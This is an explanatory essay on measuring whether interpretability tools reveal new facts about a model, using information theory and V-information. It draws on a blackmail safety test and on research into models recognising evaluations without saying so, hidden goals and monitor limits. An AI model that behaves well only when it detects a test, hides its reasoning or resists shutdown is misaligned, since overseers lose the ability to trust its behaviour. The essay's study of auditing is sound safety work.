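# Defining when an interpretability method reveals something new about a model

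## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Its tools convert the network's internal numbers into something a person can use, such as a score, a list of features or a paragraph of English. Developers and outside auditors use these tools to look for problems that a model's visible behaviour might hide, such as a concealed goal or a habit of behaving better under test than in real use. When a tool finds something, people tend to say that it "revealed" a fact about the model. The word implies that the person using the tool learned something that the evidence they already had did not show.

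A case from 2026 shows why that implication needs checking. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a Claude model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model blackmails him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. When the researchers used a tool to turn the model's internal numbers into text, the text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

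Does that tell the auditor anything that a careful reader of the transcript lacked? The scenario is obviously contrived, and someone who had never heard of interpretability might well have noted that it looks like a test. The tool could have produced the same sentence in either of two cases. It may only have described how contrived the scenario looks, in which case the auditor has gained a summary. Or Opus 4.6 may itself have been treating the scenario as a test when it chose not to blackmail. That would matter a great deal, because its restraint might then not carry over to real use.

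A reader can establish a transcript-level fact from the text alone, whereas a processing-level fact is about what the model computes, plans or intends. For example, the transcript is enough to establish that the scenario looks staged, but not that the model treated it as staged.

The published rates are consistent with both readings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's output showed signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on under 1% of ordinary user conversations. But a careful reader can also tell a benchmark problem from an ordinary conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at the 2 transcripts flagged among 50 from everyday coding work. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone may have triggered the flag.

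The auditor also cannot simply ask the model whether it recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when questioned after an interaction, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A drop in spontaneous mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model recognizes fewer tests. Asking afterward is also unreliable because the question changes the input, so the model may connect cues it had not connected while acting. It may also not answer honestly.

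Companies now include readings of this kind in the documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model judged that internal readouts tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anyone who relies on such a figure has to decide how much of it could have been learned by reading the transcripts alone.

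### Weights, activations and access

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, the large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. When the model runs on a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, which the next layer takes as input. These numbers are called activations. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, has 48 layers and produces 1,600 numbers per token at each layer. The activations depend on both the weights and the text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The weights can therefore store a fact that has no effect on the activations until the model processes a relevant input.

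An auditor's access to a model determines what they can examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients (how the output shifts as the numbers feeding into it change) and the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), each level includes the access below it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) argued that outside audits had relied mainly on black-box access, and that white-box access allows stronger attacks and more thorough interpretation.

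Authors draw the borders differently. In particular, black-box access sometimes includes the model's written reasoning and sometimes does not. This matters because an auditor who can read the reasoning starts with much stronger evidence, which leaves less for a tool to add.

### The tools that recur

A linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), is a classifier that scores an activation for some property by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built one for test awareness by averaging activations from testing contexts and from deployment contexts separately, then using the difference between the two averages as the direction to measure along. It also compared its probes with crude rules based on prompt length, a sensible check on whether a probe has found more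 than formatting.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of "features". Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to label them, and each label is a hypothesis. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add that a feature can predict a property well without being a variable the model uses.

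The logit lens takes the step that converts a model's last layer into next-token predictions and applies it to a middle layer. This gives a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and cautioned that it shows only some of what the activations hold. The Jacobian lens, a related method from 2026, replaces the layers that the logit lens skips with an average of their effect.

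Gradient attribution gives each part of the input a relevance score, which measures how much a small change in that part would shift the model's answer. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), models make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, and the method gives one score per field.

The remaining tools are verbalizers, language models that turn a target model's activations into text. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about those activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt with placeholder tokens, add the target model's activations into the oracle's processing at those positions, and ask questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They train the oracle on examples with known answers.

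A natural language autoencoder, the tool in the blackmail case, needs no question and no known answers. It has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match but does not check whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since extended the method to several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers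 convey anything beyond the input text and their own general knowledge.

### Notation

Six symbols cover the parts of the problem. The target model is the one that the auditor is examining.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the blackmail case |
|---|---|---|
| Y | The question: the fact about the target model that the auditor wants to know | Whether Opus 4.6 treated the scenario as a test when it chose |
| T | The transcript: what the target model has read and written up to the point studied | The scenario and the model's reasoning |
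| B | The baseline: the evidence the auditor has without the tool | T, perhaps with answers to follow-up questions |
| W | The tool output | The autoencoder's text |
| θ | The target model's weights | The weights of Opus 4.6 |
| V | The set of predictors that the observer can use | Whatever a human reader can work out in the time available |

The observer is the person or program that reads the evidence. A predictor is any rule that turns evidence into probabilities for the possible answers to Y. A linear classifier and a team of specialists with a month to work are both observers, but their sets V of predictors are very different.

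Y is a random variable whose probabilities describe the auditor's uncertainty, since the model either did or did not treat the scenario as a test. Sometimes these probabilities come from an actual random draw. Zhong and colleagues, for example, trained 720 models on decision rules that they drew at random, so the chance of any given rule is known. An audit of a single released model involves no such draw, so every figure in bits depends partly on what the auditor thought likely beforehand.

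### Four quantities, with coins

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) explains the measures through a guessing game. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome and then receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct forecast and large for a confident wrong one. On average, forecasters receive the smallest penalty when they state what they believe.

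Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average log loss, in bits, of a forecaster who knows only the true probabilities of Y's outcomes. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and zero for a two-headed coin.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|W), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once the forecaster has also seen W. Suppose Y is the result of a fair coin toss and W is the report of a friend who saw the coin and is right 90% of the time, whichever way it landed. After hearing the report, the forecaster still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

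Mutual information is the amount by which knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y: I(Y;W) = H(Y) − H(Y|W). The friend's word gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Conditional mutual information measures how much W tells someone about Y when they already know B: I(Y;W|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,W). It can be smaller or larger than I(Y;W). If B is a clear photograph of the coin, the friend's 0.53 bits drop to zero, because nothing remains to learn. If Y is whether two fair coin tosses match, the second toss alone gives 0 bits about Y, but it gives the full 1 bit to someone who has seen the first. A tool's score in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to what is already known.

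The chain rule relates these quantities: I(Y;(B,W)) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;W|B). The auditor ends up with the information from the baseline plus what the tool added, and a claim that the tool "revealed" something concerns only the second term. All four quantities assume a forecaster who can work out everything the evidence implies, however long that takes. Real auditors cannot, so the list of symbols includes V.

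### A toy model

A very small example makes it possible to work these quantities out exactly. Let the inputs a and b be fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. A third fair bit, s, is hidden in the weights, and all three are independent. The model's answer is

Y = a XOR (s AND b),

where AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 only if exactly one of them is. When s = 0 the model simply repeats a. When s = 1 it returns a XOR b. The hidden bit therefore decides whether the second input counts, a miniature version of a rule that training has put into a model and that the text does not display.

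Before answering, the model computes the activation h = (a, b, s AND b). In the notation above, θ is s, and the transcript T is the pair (a, b), taken just before the model answers. The question Y is the model's upcoming answer. W is whatever a tool computes from h or from s. The baseline B might be T alone, or T together with answers the auditor has collected on other inputs. The variables a, b and s have only eight combinations, all equally likely, so anyone can check a result by listing them.

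### The order of judgement

Someone who has to judge a claim that a tool revealed something can take it in four steps.

1. Find the theoretical ceiling. The tool computed W from weights and activations, and by the data processing inequality W cannot carry more information about Y than they do. The auditor should know how high that limit is, and whether the baseline already reaches it.
2. Choose the observer and the baseline. "New" means new to someone with particular evidence and particular abilities. The gain over the baseline is the drop in that observer's prediction loss on Y when W joins B.
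3. Check where the content came from. A sentence about a constructed scenario could derive from the target model's processing, from the input text, or from what the verbalizer knows about safety tests in general.
4. Convert the gain into audit power: the probability that an auditor detects a specified property when it is present, at a fixed false-alarm rate and budget. A gain in bits can be real and still too small, or too badly placed, to change what the auditor catches.

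## What the data processing inequality rules out and what it allows

The data processing inequality limits what a tool can reveal. Suppose a tool reads some evidence X, such as an activation, and computes an output W from it. The computation can involve randomness, as when a verbalizer samples its words, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the question Y. Then someone who has seen X and can work out everything it implies learns nothing more about Y from W. In this case the variables form a Markov chain, written Y → X → W, which means that W depends on Y only through X, or in symbols, I(Y;W|X) = 0. The arrows do not imply that Y causes X.

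For any such chain, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;X).

Chodrow proves it by applying the chain rule to the pair (X,W) in both orders:

I(Y;(X,W)) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;W|X)

I(Y;(X,W)) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;X|W)

The last term of the first line is zero because of the Markov chain. Both lines equal the same quantity, so I(Y;X) = I(Y;W) + I(Y;X|W). The inequality follows because conditional mutual information is never negative. The proof also shows that the loss is I(Y;X|W), the information about Y that someone who has read only W could still gain from X.

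A friend who reports the coin toss from the previous section correctly 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits about it. If that friend tells a second person, who passes the report on correctly 90% of the time, the final report is right 82% of the time and gives only 0.32 bits.

The theorem can help evaluate a tool's output. If W contains information about Y that the weights and activations lack, that information came from somewhere else. For instance, a researcher who already suspects a hidden goal may label an ambiguous feature to match. The label then includes the researcher's prior knowledge, so the Markov chain from the target model's numbers to the output no longer holds.

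### What the theorem did to probes

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the data processing inequality to challenge a common practice in language research. Researchers trained probes to predict grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of language models such as BERT. When a probe did well, they often concluded that the model had encoded knowledge of grammar.

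BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they hold no more information about any grammatical property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, some function can recover the sentence from its activations. Applying that function is also data processing, so the sentence holds no more information about the property than the activations do. The two amounts are therefore equal for any property, however good or bad the model is.

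Pimentel and colleagues argued for the assumption informally, noting that there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models. With random starting weights and ordinary training, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no collisions (different prompts with the same activation). They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until the model produces a matching activation, so it needs the weights. The result can fail when activations are rounded. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*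 (2025) reports some collisions with 4-bit activations, but none with 8-bit activations or at full precision.

Nikolaou's proof also covers networks at initialization, so an untrained network, which has learned nothing about grammar, holds as much information about parts of speech as a trained one. A successful probe of the trained network therefore cannot show that it holds more information than the untrained one.

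The argument also challenged the usual advice on choosing probes. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task by itself instead of finding structure in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of mutual information, whichever of these it does. But a perfect probe would then measure how much information a sentence contains about its own grammar, which is a fact about language and not about BERT.

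Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues showed that real measurements can contradict the theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, which is impossible for true mutual information, since BERT's activations determine which word they belong to and hence its fastText vector. The probes had too little training data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define "ease of extraction" instead. A year later, in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) attributed the odd result to the assumption that the observer knows the true probabilities. They added that with unlimited data and computation, nobody would have a reason to use a pretrained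 model's representations.

### Known and unknown weights

The 2020 argument is about language and treats BERT as a fixed function. When an auditor asks about the target model instead, the result depends on whether the weights are fixed. Denamganaï (2026) analyzes both cases in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

Suppose the observer knows the weights θ. The weights and the transcript T together determine every activation h, so this observer could compute h without being shown it. Hence

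I(Y;h|T,θ) = 0,

and the activations add nothing to the transcript.

Now suppose the observer does not know the weights. The activations depend on θ as well as on T, so they are also evidence about θ, for example about a disposition that fine-tuning put there. The chain rule shows how much this can be worth. Given T, expand the information that h and θ jointly hold about Y in both orders:

I(Y;θ|T) + I(Y;h|T,θ) = I(Y;h|T) + I(Y;θ|T,h)

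The second term on the left is the zero from the known-weights case. Dropping it and rearranging gives

I(Y;h|T) = I(Y;θ|T) − I(Y;θ|T,h) ≤ I(Y;θ|T).

So whatever the activations add to the transcript is information that the weights hold about Y. The same bound applies to any output W that a tool computes from the weights, the transcript and unrelated randomness. This is the ceiling to look for when the baseline is the transcript:

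I(Y;W|T) ≤ I(Y;θ|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,θ).

If the weights and transcript together determine Y, the last term is zero and the ceiling is H(Y|T), all the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading the transcript. If Y depends on random sampling that hasn't happened yet, some uncertainty remains even for an observer who knows the weights, and no tool can remove it.

A tool that reads a single activation may fall well short of this limit. Denamganaï points out that the next layer also draws on activations at earlier positions in the text. The model's later behaviour can therefore depend on information that this activation does not contain. If a verbalizer describes one activation and mentions no plan, a plan may still be present at another position.

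### Facts that the transcript settles

Whether the ceiling is above zero depends on the kind of fact. Denamganaï separates the kinds by asking which forward passes fit the evidence. A forward pass here is one run of the model, including its weights, input and computation. Evidence settles a statement if the statement is true of every forward pass that would produce that evidence. The transcript settles "the user asks about trademark law", because this is true of any model reading that text. It does not settle "a hint in the prompt caused the answer", because two models could read the same text and write the same answer for different reasons.

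More evidence leaves fewer possible forward passes, so it can only add to the set of settled statements. A monitor that reads the transcript and something else can therefore beat an ideal reader of the transcript only on statements that the transcript does not settle, such as processing-level facts. A monitor that reads only an activation may do worse than a transcript reader on transcript-level facts. Nikolaou's result does not change this, because recovering the text from the activation requires the weights.

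Denamganaï's Proposition 3.7 puts this in bits. Let Y be a transcript-level fact, so that Y = g(T) for some function g, and let W be a verbalizer's text about the activation h. Then

(i) I(Y;W|T) = 0

(ii) I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T) = H(Y)

Part (i) holds because the transcript leaves no uncertainty about Y for the text to remove, so the text cannot add information about transcript-level facts. Part (ii) applies the data processing inequality twice, first from h to W and then from T to h. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) relate information to accuracy for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning as well as its prompt. They prove that the reasoning raises the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning adds, so accuracy cannot rise when I is zero.

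Two of the proposition's assumptions may not hold. Denamganaï assumes that the weights are independent of the conversation, which is false when the transcript includes the target model's own words, since those depend on its weights. This does not affect the result, because nothing else can change Y once the transcript fixes it. The other assumption is that the verbalizer's text depends on the forward pass only through h. But a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so its weights also reflect θ. To an observer who does not know θ, its text could in principle carry information that h alone lacks, and then the step I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;h) can fail. The outer limit in part (ii) and the general ceiling I(Y;θ|T) still hold.

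Under the proposition, the value of the autoencoder's sentence in the blackmail case depends on which of two readings is correct. If "constructed scenario" describes how the prompt looks, the sentence's value to an ideal reader of the transcript is exactly zero. If it reports that Opus 4.6 treated the scenario as a test, its value is at most the uncertainty the transcript leaves about that, which could be considerable. The inequality cannot determine which reading is correct.

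### The toy model in bits

In the toy model, the answer is Y = a XOR (s AND b), the transcript is (a, b), and the activation is h = (a, b, s AND b). Before seeing the transcript or the activation, an auditor who does not know the hidden bit s has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, because both answers are equally likely.

When b = 0, which happens half the time, the model repeats a whatever s is, so the transcript determines the answer. When b = 1, the answer is a if s = 0 and the opposite of a if s = 1. Since s is a fair bit, the auditor can then do no better than chance. The average remaining uncertainty is H(Y|T) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the transcript gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits about Y. The activation contains both a and the bit s AND b, which together determine the answer, so it gives the full 1 bit. Adding the activation to the transcript therefore gains 0.5 bits, equal to the ceiling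 I(Y;s|T).

The auditor's accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. With information measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), the bound from Anwar and colleagues allows a rise of up to 83 percentage points, so the actual rise of 25 points is well within it.

If the auditor knows s, the transcript alone determines the answer, because the auditor can calculate a XOR (s AND b). The transcript and the activation then each give 1 bit about the answer, so the gain is 0, even though the model, the activation and the tool are unchanged.

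The next table compares this question with two others for an auditor who does not initially know s. Each entry is the number of bits that one kind of evidence gives by itself.

| Question | Transcript (a, b) | Activation h | Weights s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a and b differ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What will the model answer? | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Does the second input ever count (is s = 1)? | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

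The transcript already shows whether a and b differ, so the activation adds no information about that. Whether the second input ever counts depends on the weights, and the activation reveals this only when b = 1. When b = 0, h is the same for both values of s, so even a perfect reading of h would miss the hidden rule. An auditor who looks for a concealed disposition in activations therefore needs inputs that trigger it.

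The zero in the middle row means that the weights alone provide no information about the answer, since a is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The weights and the transcript together determine the answer.

A fact can also change kind as the transcript grows. Once the model has written its answer, the transcript contains Y, so an auditor who can wait until then doesn't need a tool to learn it. If b was 1, the answer also reveals s.

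### Does holding the weights count as knowing them?

The gain of 0.5 bits required an auditor who does not know s. But a white-box auditor has the target model's weights on disk, so one could argue that this auditor already knows them, the known-weights case applies, and the tool adds nothing.

If that is right, every calculation for a white-box audit has to condition on the weights, θ. For any fact that the weights and transcript together fix, H(Y|T,θ) = 0, so every tool scores zero. A complete and correct account of why Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle would score zero, and so would the discovery of a hidden goal after a month of work by a team of specialists. On this definition, white-box interpretability can never reveal such a fact to people who have the weights and transcript, even though they are best placed to practise it.

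If we treat the weights as known, every summary of them scores zero because it adds no information. Treating them as unknown avoids the zeros but ranks tools absurdly. By the data processing inequality, no summary of the weights can hold more information than the weights themselves, so a tool that only copied the weight file would get the highest possible score, even though the auditor already had the file. A clear sentence naming a hidden goal could at best tie with that copy. Neither choice gives a usable definition of insight.

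Someone can possess information without knowing what it reveals. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. With unlimited computation one could decrypt them, so they have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, and decrypting them adds none. But a spy who cannot break the code does not know the plans. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, by D'Agostino and Floridi, discusses a similar puzzle in the philosophy of logic. On the usual view, a valid conclusion contains no information beyond its premises. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that this view fits badly with how hard deduction can be, because no general procedure can decide every question in first-order logic, and even the much simpler Boolean logic is probably intractable.

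An experiment suggests that having the weights of even a small neural network is not always enough to know what it computes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patient data and planted in most of them an unusual relationship between laboratory values and the risk of death. They then pasted the weights into a prompt and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to explain what each network computed. Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 runs with 3,457 weights and the same instructions. In failed runs, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned.

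When Liu and Yang gave Astra a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. Being able to compute greatly improved Astra's results, but access to the weights made no measurable difference. This doesn't show that audits of language models can do without the weights, because these were small networks with simple planted patterns. Queries can easily expose such patterns, just as one query with b = 1 exposes s in the toy model. The result is still strong evidence against the reply that whoever holds the weights already knows what they imply, since Astra couldn't reliably work through even a few thousand weights without the tool.

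Contrary to the theory, extra evidence can also make real auditors worse. More access never lowers mutual information, because an ideal observer ignores whatever does not help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four large language models, and varied how much of each model's internals the detectors could read. On kinds of lies absent from the training data, more access did not always help, but larger detectors still did better.

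The ceiling is still useful. If the transcript settles a fact, no tool can reveal that fact to an ideal reader of the transcript, and any claim that one did is mistaken. The tool may still save a human reader hours of work or point out something the reader would have missed. Mutual information doesn't measure that help, because it places no limit on what the reader can compute. A measure that includes it has to specify what the observer can compute, so V-information, which Xu and colleagues propose as an alternative, starts from the set V of predictors available to the observer.

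## Measuring information for an observer with limited computation

V-information measures how much a piece of evidence improves the best forecast available to an observer who can use only the predictors in V.

### The definition

Xu and colleagues call the set V a predictive family. Each predictor f in V accepts either evidence x or a blank input ∅, which stands for having no evidence. V might contain every logistic regression, or every network obtainable by fine-tuning a particular language model.

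V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which means that the observer can always disregard the evidence. If a predictor in V ever returns some set of probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that returns those same probabilities for every input, including the blank. In a logistic regression, for example, setting the weights on the inputs to zero gives the same prediction for every input.

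V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that the predictors in V can achieve, with or without the evidence X:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

Here E is the average over cases, and inf is the lowest value that predictors in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-information from X to Y is the difference between the two losses:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

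This can equal mutual information even when V is small, as long as V contains good predictors for the question at hand. In the coin example, an observer needs only two rules, "trust the friend 90%" and "say one half", to get the full 0.53 bits.

If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the V-information is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the fraction of that variance the regression explains.

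### Which properties of mutual information survive

V-information is never negative, because an observer given X can ignore it and predict Y as well as it could without X. This assumption, called optional ignorance, guarantees that H_V(Y|X) is no larger than H_V(Y). V-information is zero when X and Y are independent, and it equals mutual information when V contains every possible function.

Adding predictors to V can lower either entropy but never raise it. The information is the difference between the two entropies, so it can rise or fall. If every V under comparison includes a predictor that outputs the true base rates, the entropy without the evidence is the same for all of them, and a larger V never yields less information from the same evidence.

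For an observer with limited computation, two variables don't always give equal information about each other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. The primes therefore give an observer with a realistic computer far more information about the product than the product gives about the primes.

The data processing inequality fails too, as the encrypted messages from the previous section show. Suppose the opponent uses RSA, a standard encryption scheme, and the public key is known. The plain text and the encrypted text then have the same mutual information with any question Y, such as whether the opponent plans to attack. But if V is a set of ordinary language-processing programs, they get almost nothing from the encrypted text X and a good deal from the decrypted text t(X):

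I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, reply that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and has no counterpart for V-information.

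Xu and colleagues showed how this restriction can help by trying to recover the order of frames in 20-frame videos of moving digits. In one version, the digits moved by fixed rules, so mutual information was the same for every pair of frames and could not reveal their order. Using V-information instead, with an image-predicting neural network as the observer, they recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

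### The toy model when the auditor knows the weights

Suppose the auditor knows that the toy model's hidden bit s is 1, so that Y = a XOR b. The transcript (a, b) then determines Y, so a tool can't add any mutual information about Y.

Let the observer be a logistic regression. It forms a score z = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b and gives the answer 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Write z₀₁ for the score when a = 0 and b = 1, and so on. The correct answer is 1 for inputs 01 and 10, and 0 for inputs 00 and 11. But because the score is a weighted sum,

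z₀₀ + z₁₁ = z₀₁ + z₁₀ = 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂.

The average score, m, is therefore the same for inputs whose answer is 1 as for inputs whose answer is 0, whatever weights the observer picks.

To see that the best it can do is to answer one half every time, let φ(z) = log₂(1 + eᶻ). This is the loss when the correct answer is 0, and φ(−z) is the loss when it is 1. The average loss over the four inputs is

L = ¼[φ(z₀₀) + φ(z₁₁) + φ(−z₀₁) + φ(−z₁₀)].

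The function φ curves upward, so its average at two points is at least its value at their midpoint. Applying this to each pair of inputs, and then to m and −m, gives

L ≥ ½[φ(m) + φ(−m)] ≥ φ(0) = 1 bit.

The loss equals 1 bit only if all four scores are zero, which means all the weights are zero and the prediction is always one half. The observer does as well with no input, so I_V((a, b) → Y) = 0.

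Suppose the same observer also has a tool that outputs W = a XOR b. With the score z = −k + 2kW, the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ), which approaches zero as k grows and is below 0.0001 bits at k = 10. So I_V(W → Y) = 1 bit, although the tool adds no mutual information beyond what the transcript provides.

The model's activation h = (a, b, s AND b) doesn't help this observer either. When s = 1, h is (a, b, b), so a linear probe on h gets 0 bits about the answer, even though h fully determines it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

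### Estimating V-information from samples

In the toy model the probabilities are known exactly. Elsewhere, a researcher has to replace the averages in the definition with averages over N examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate Î_V is close to the true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictors in V can fit random noise on N examples. It typically shrinks as 1/√N, so the estimate is most reliable when V is simple and there are many examples. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as activations.

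The guarantee requires the log of every predicted probability to lie between −B and B, so no predictor may give any answer a probability too close to zero. Logistic regression with unlimited weights does not meet this condition. The examples must also be drawn independently from the distribution. Finally, the theorem applies to the predictor in V that best fits the sample, which training a large neural network may not find.

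The bound is also loose. If predictions must stay between 1% and 99%, the second term alone is 0.36 bits for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. It falls to 0.01 bits only at about 13 million examples. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but there is still reason to doubt small reported gains. Zhang and colleagues treat estimates below 0.01 bits as zero when they test datasets, and they note that conclusions beyond the dataset would need the bound.

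Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They fine-tune one copy of a model to predict Y from X and another to predict Y from a blank, then compare their losses on held-out examples. When they trained four models for ten rounds on a dataset of sentence pairs, the models became less certain of correct answers long before they started getting them wrong, so the estimates of usable information had fallen to their lowest by the end, though accuracy had barely declined.

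Independent draws are the hardest condition to meet in an audit. They require many target models with known answers to Y, such as the 720 models that Zhong and colleagues trained on randomly drawn rules. The resulting figure applies to a newly released model only as far as it resembles those in the sample.

### Information in a single case

V-information is an average, but the claim that a tool revealed something about Opus 4.6 in the blackmail test concerns one case. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information, or PVI, for a single piece of evidence x and its true answer y:

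PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the best predictor in V with the evidence and g is the best without it. Averaging PVI over the whole distribution gives the V-information. When the friend reports the coin correctly, the PVI is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. When the friend is wrong, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, as before.

A negative PVI means that the evidence lowered the observer's probability for the true answer below the base rate. The evidence may have been misleading, or the recorded answer may be wrong. For example, "Cynthia chewed." had a PVI of −3.5 bits in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. It was labelled "ungrammatical", which Ethayarajh and colleagues judged to be a mistake. The observer's best guess can still be right when PVI is negative. If the base rate for the true answer is 90%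 and the evidence lowers the observer's probability to 80%, the PVI is −0.17 bits.

PVI cannot settle the blackmail case, because computing it requires the true answer, which nobody knows. PVI also depends on the distribution the case comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of the review "That was great!", whose PVI would differ between a set of restaurant reviews and a set of film reviews.

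They also warn that the average PVI of a subset is not its V-information, because g and g′ were fitted to the whole distribution. This matters when a developer presents only a tool's successes. Someone who looked only at the friend's correct reports would credit the friend with 0.85 bits per report instead of 0.53.

### Where the processing function comes from

In a short blog post, lydianottingham objects that examples like decryption take the processing function as given, when the extra information comes from the choice of that function. Someone had to learn the function, almost certainly from far more data than it is later applied to. Decrypting a message by brute force requires knowing the procedure, and picking out the plain text from many gibberish candidates requires knowing the language.

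This objection does not apply to the RSA example. An observer who knows the public key can check a candidate plaintext by encrypting it and comparing the result with the encrypted message, which requires no knowledge of the language. The public key also determines the private key, although deriving it takes an impractical amount of computation. Decryption therefore gives the observer only the result of a computation. The XOR tool is even simpler, because it needs no training data and an auditor who knows that s = 1 already knows which function to compute.

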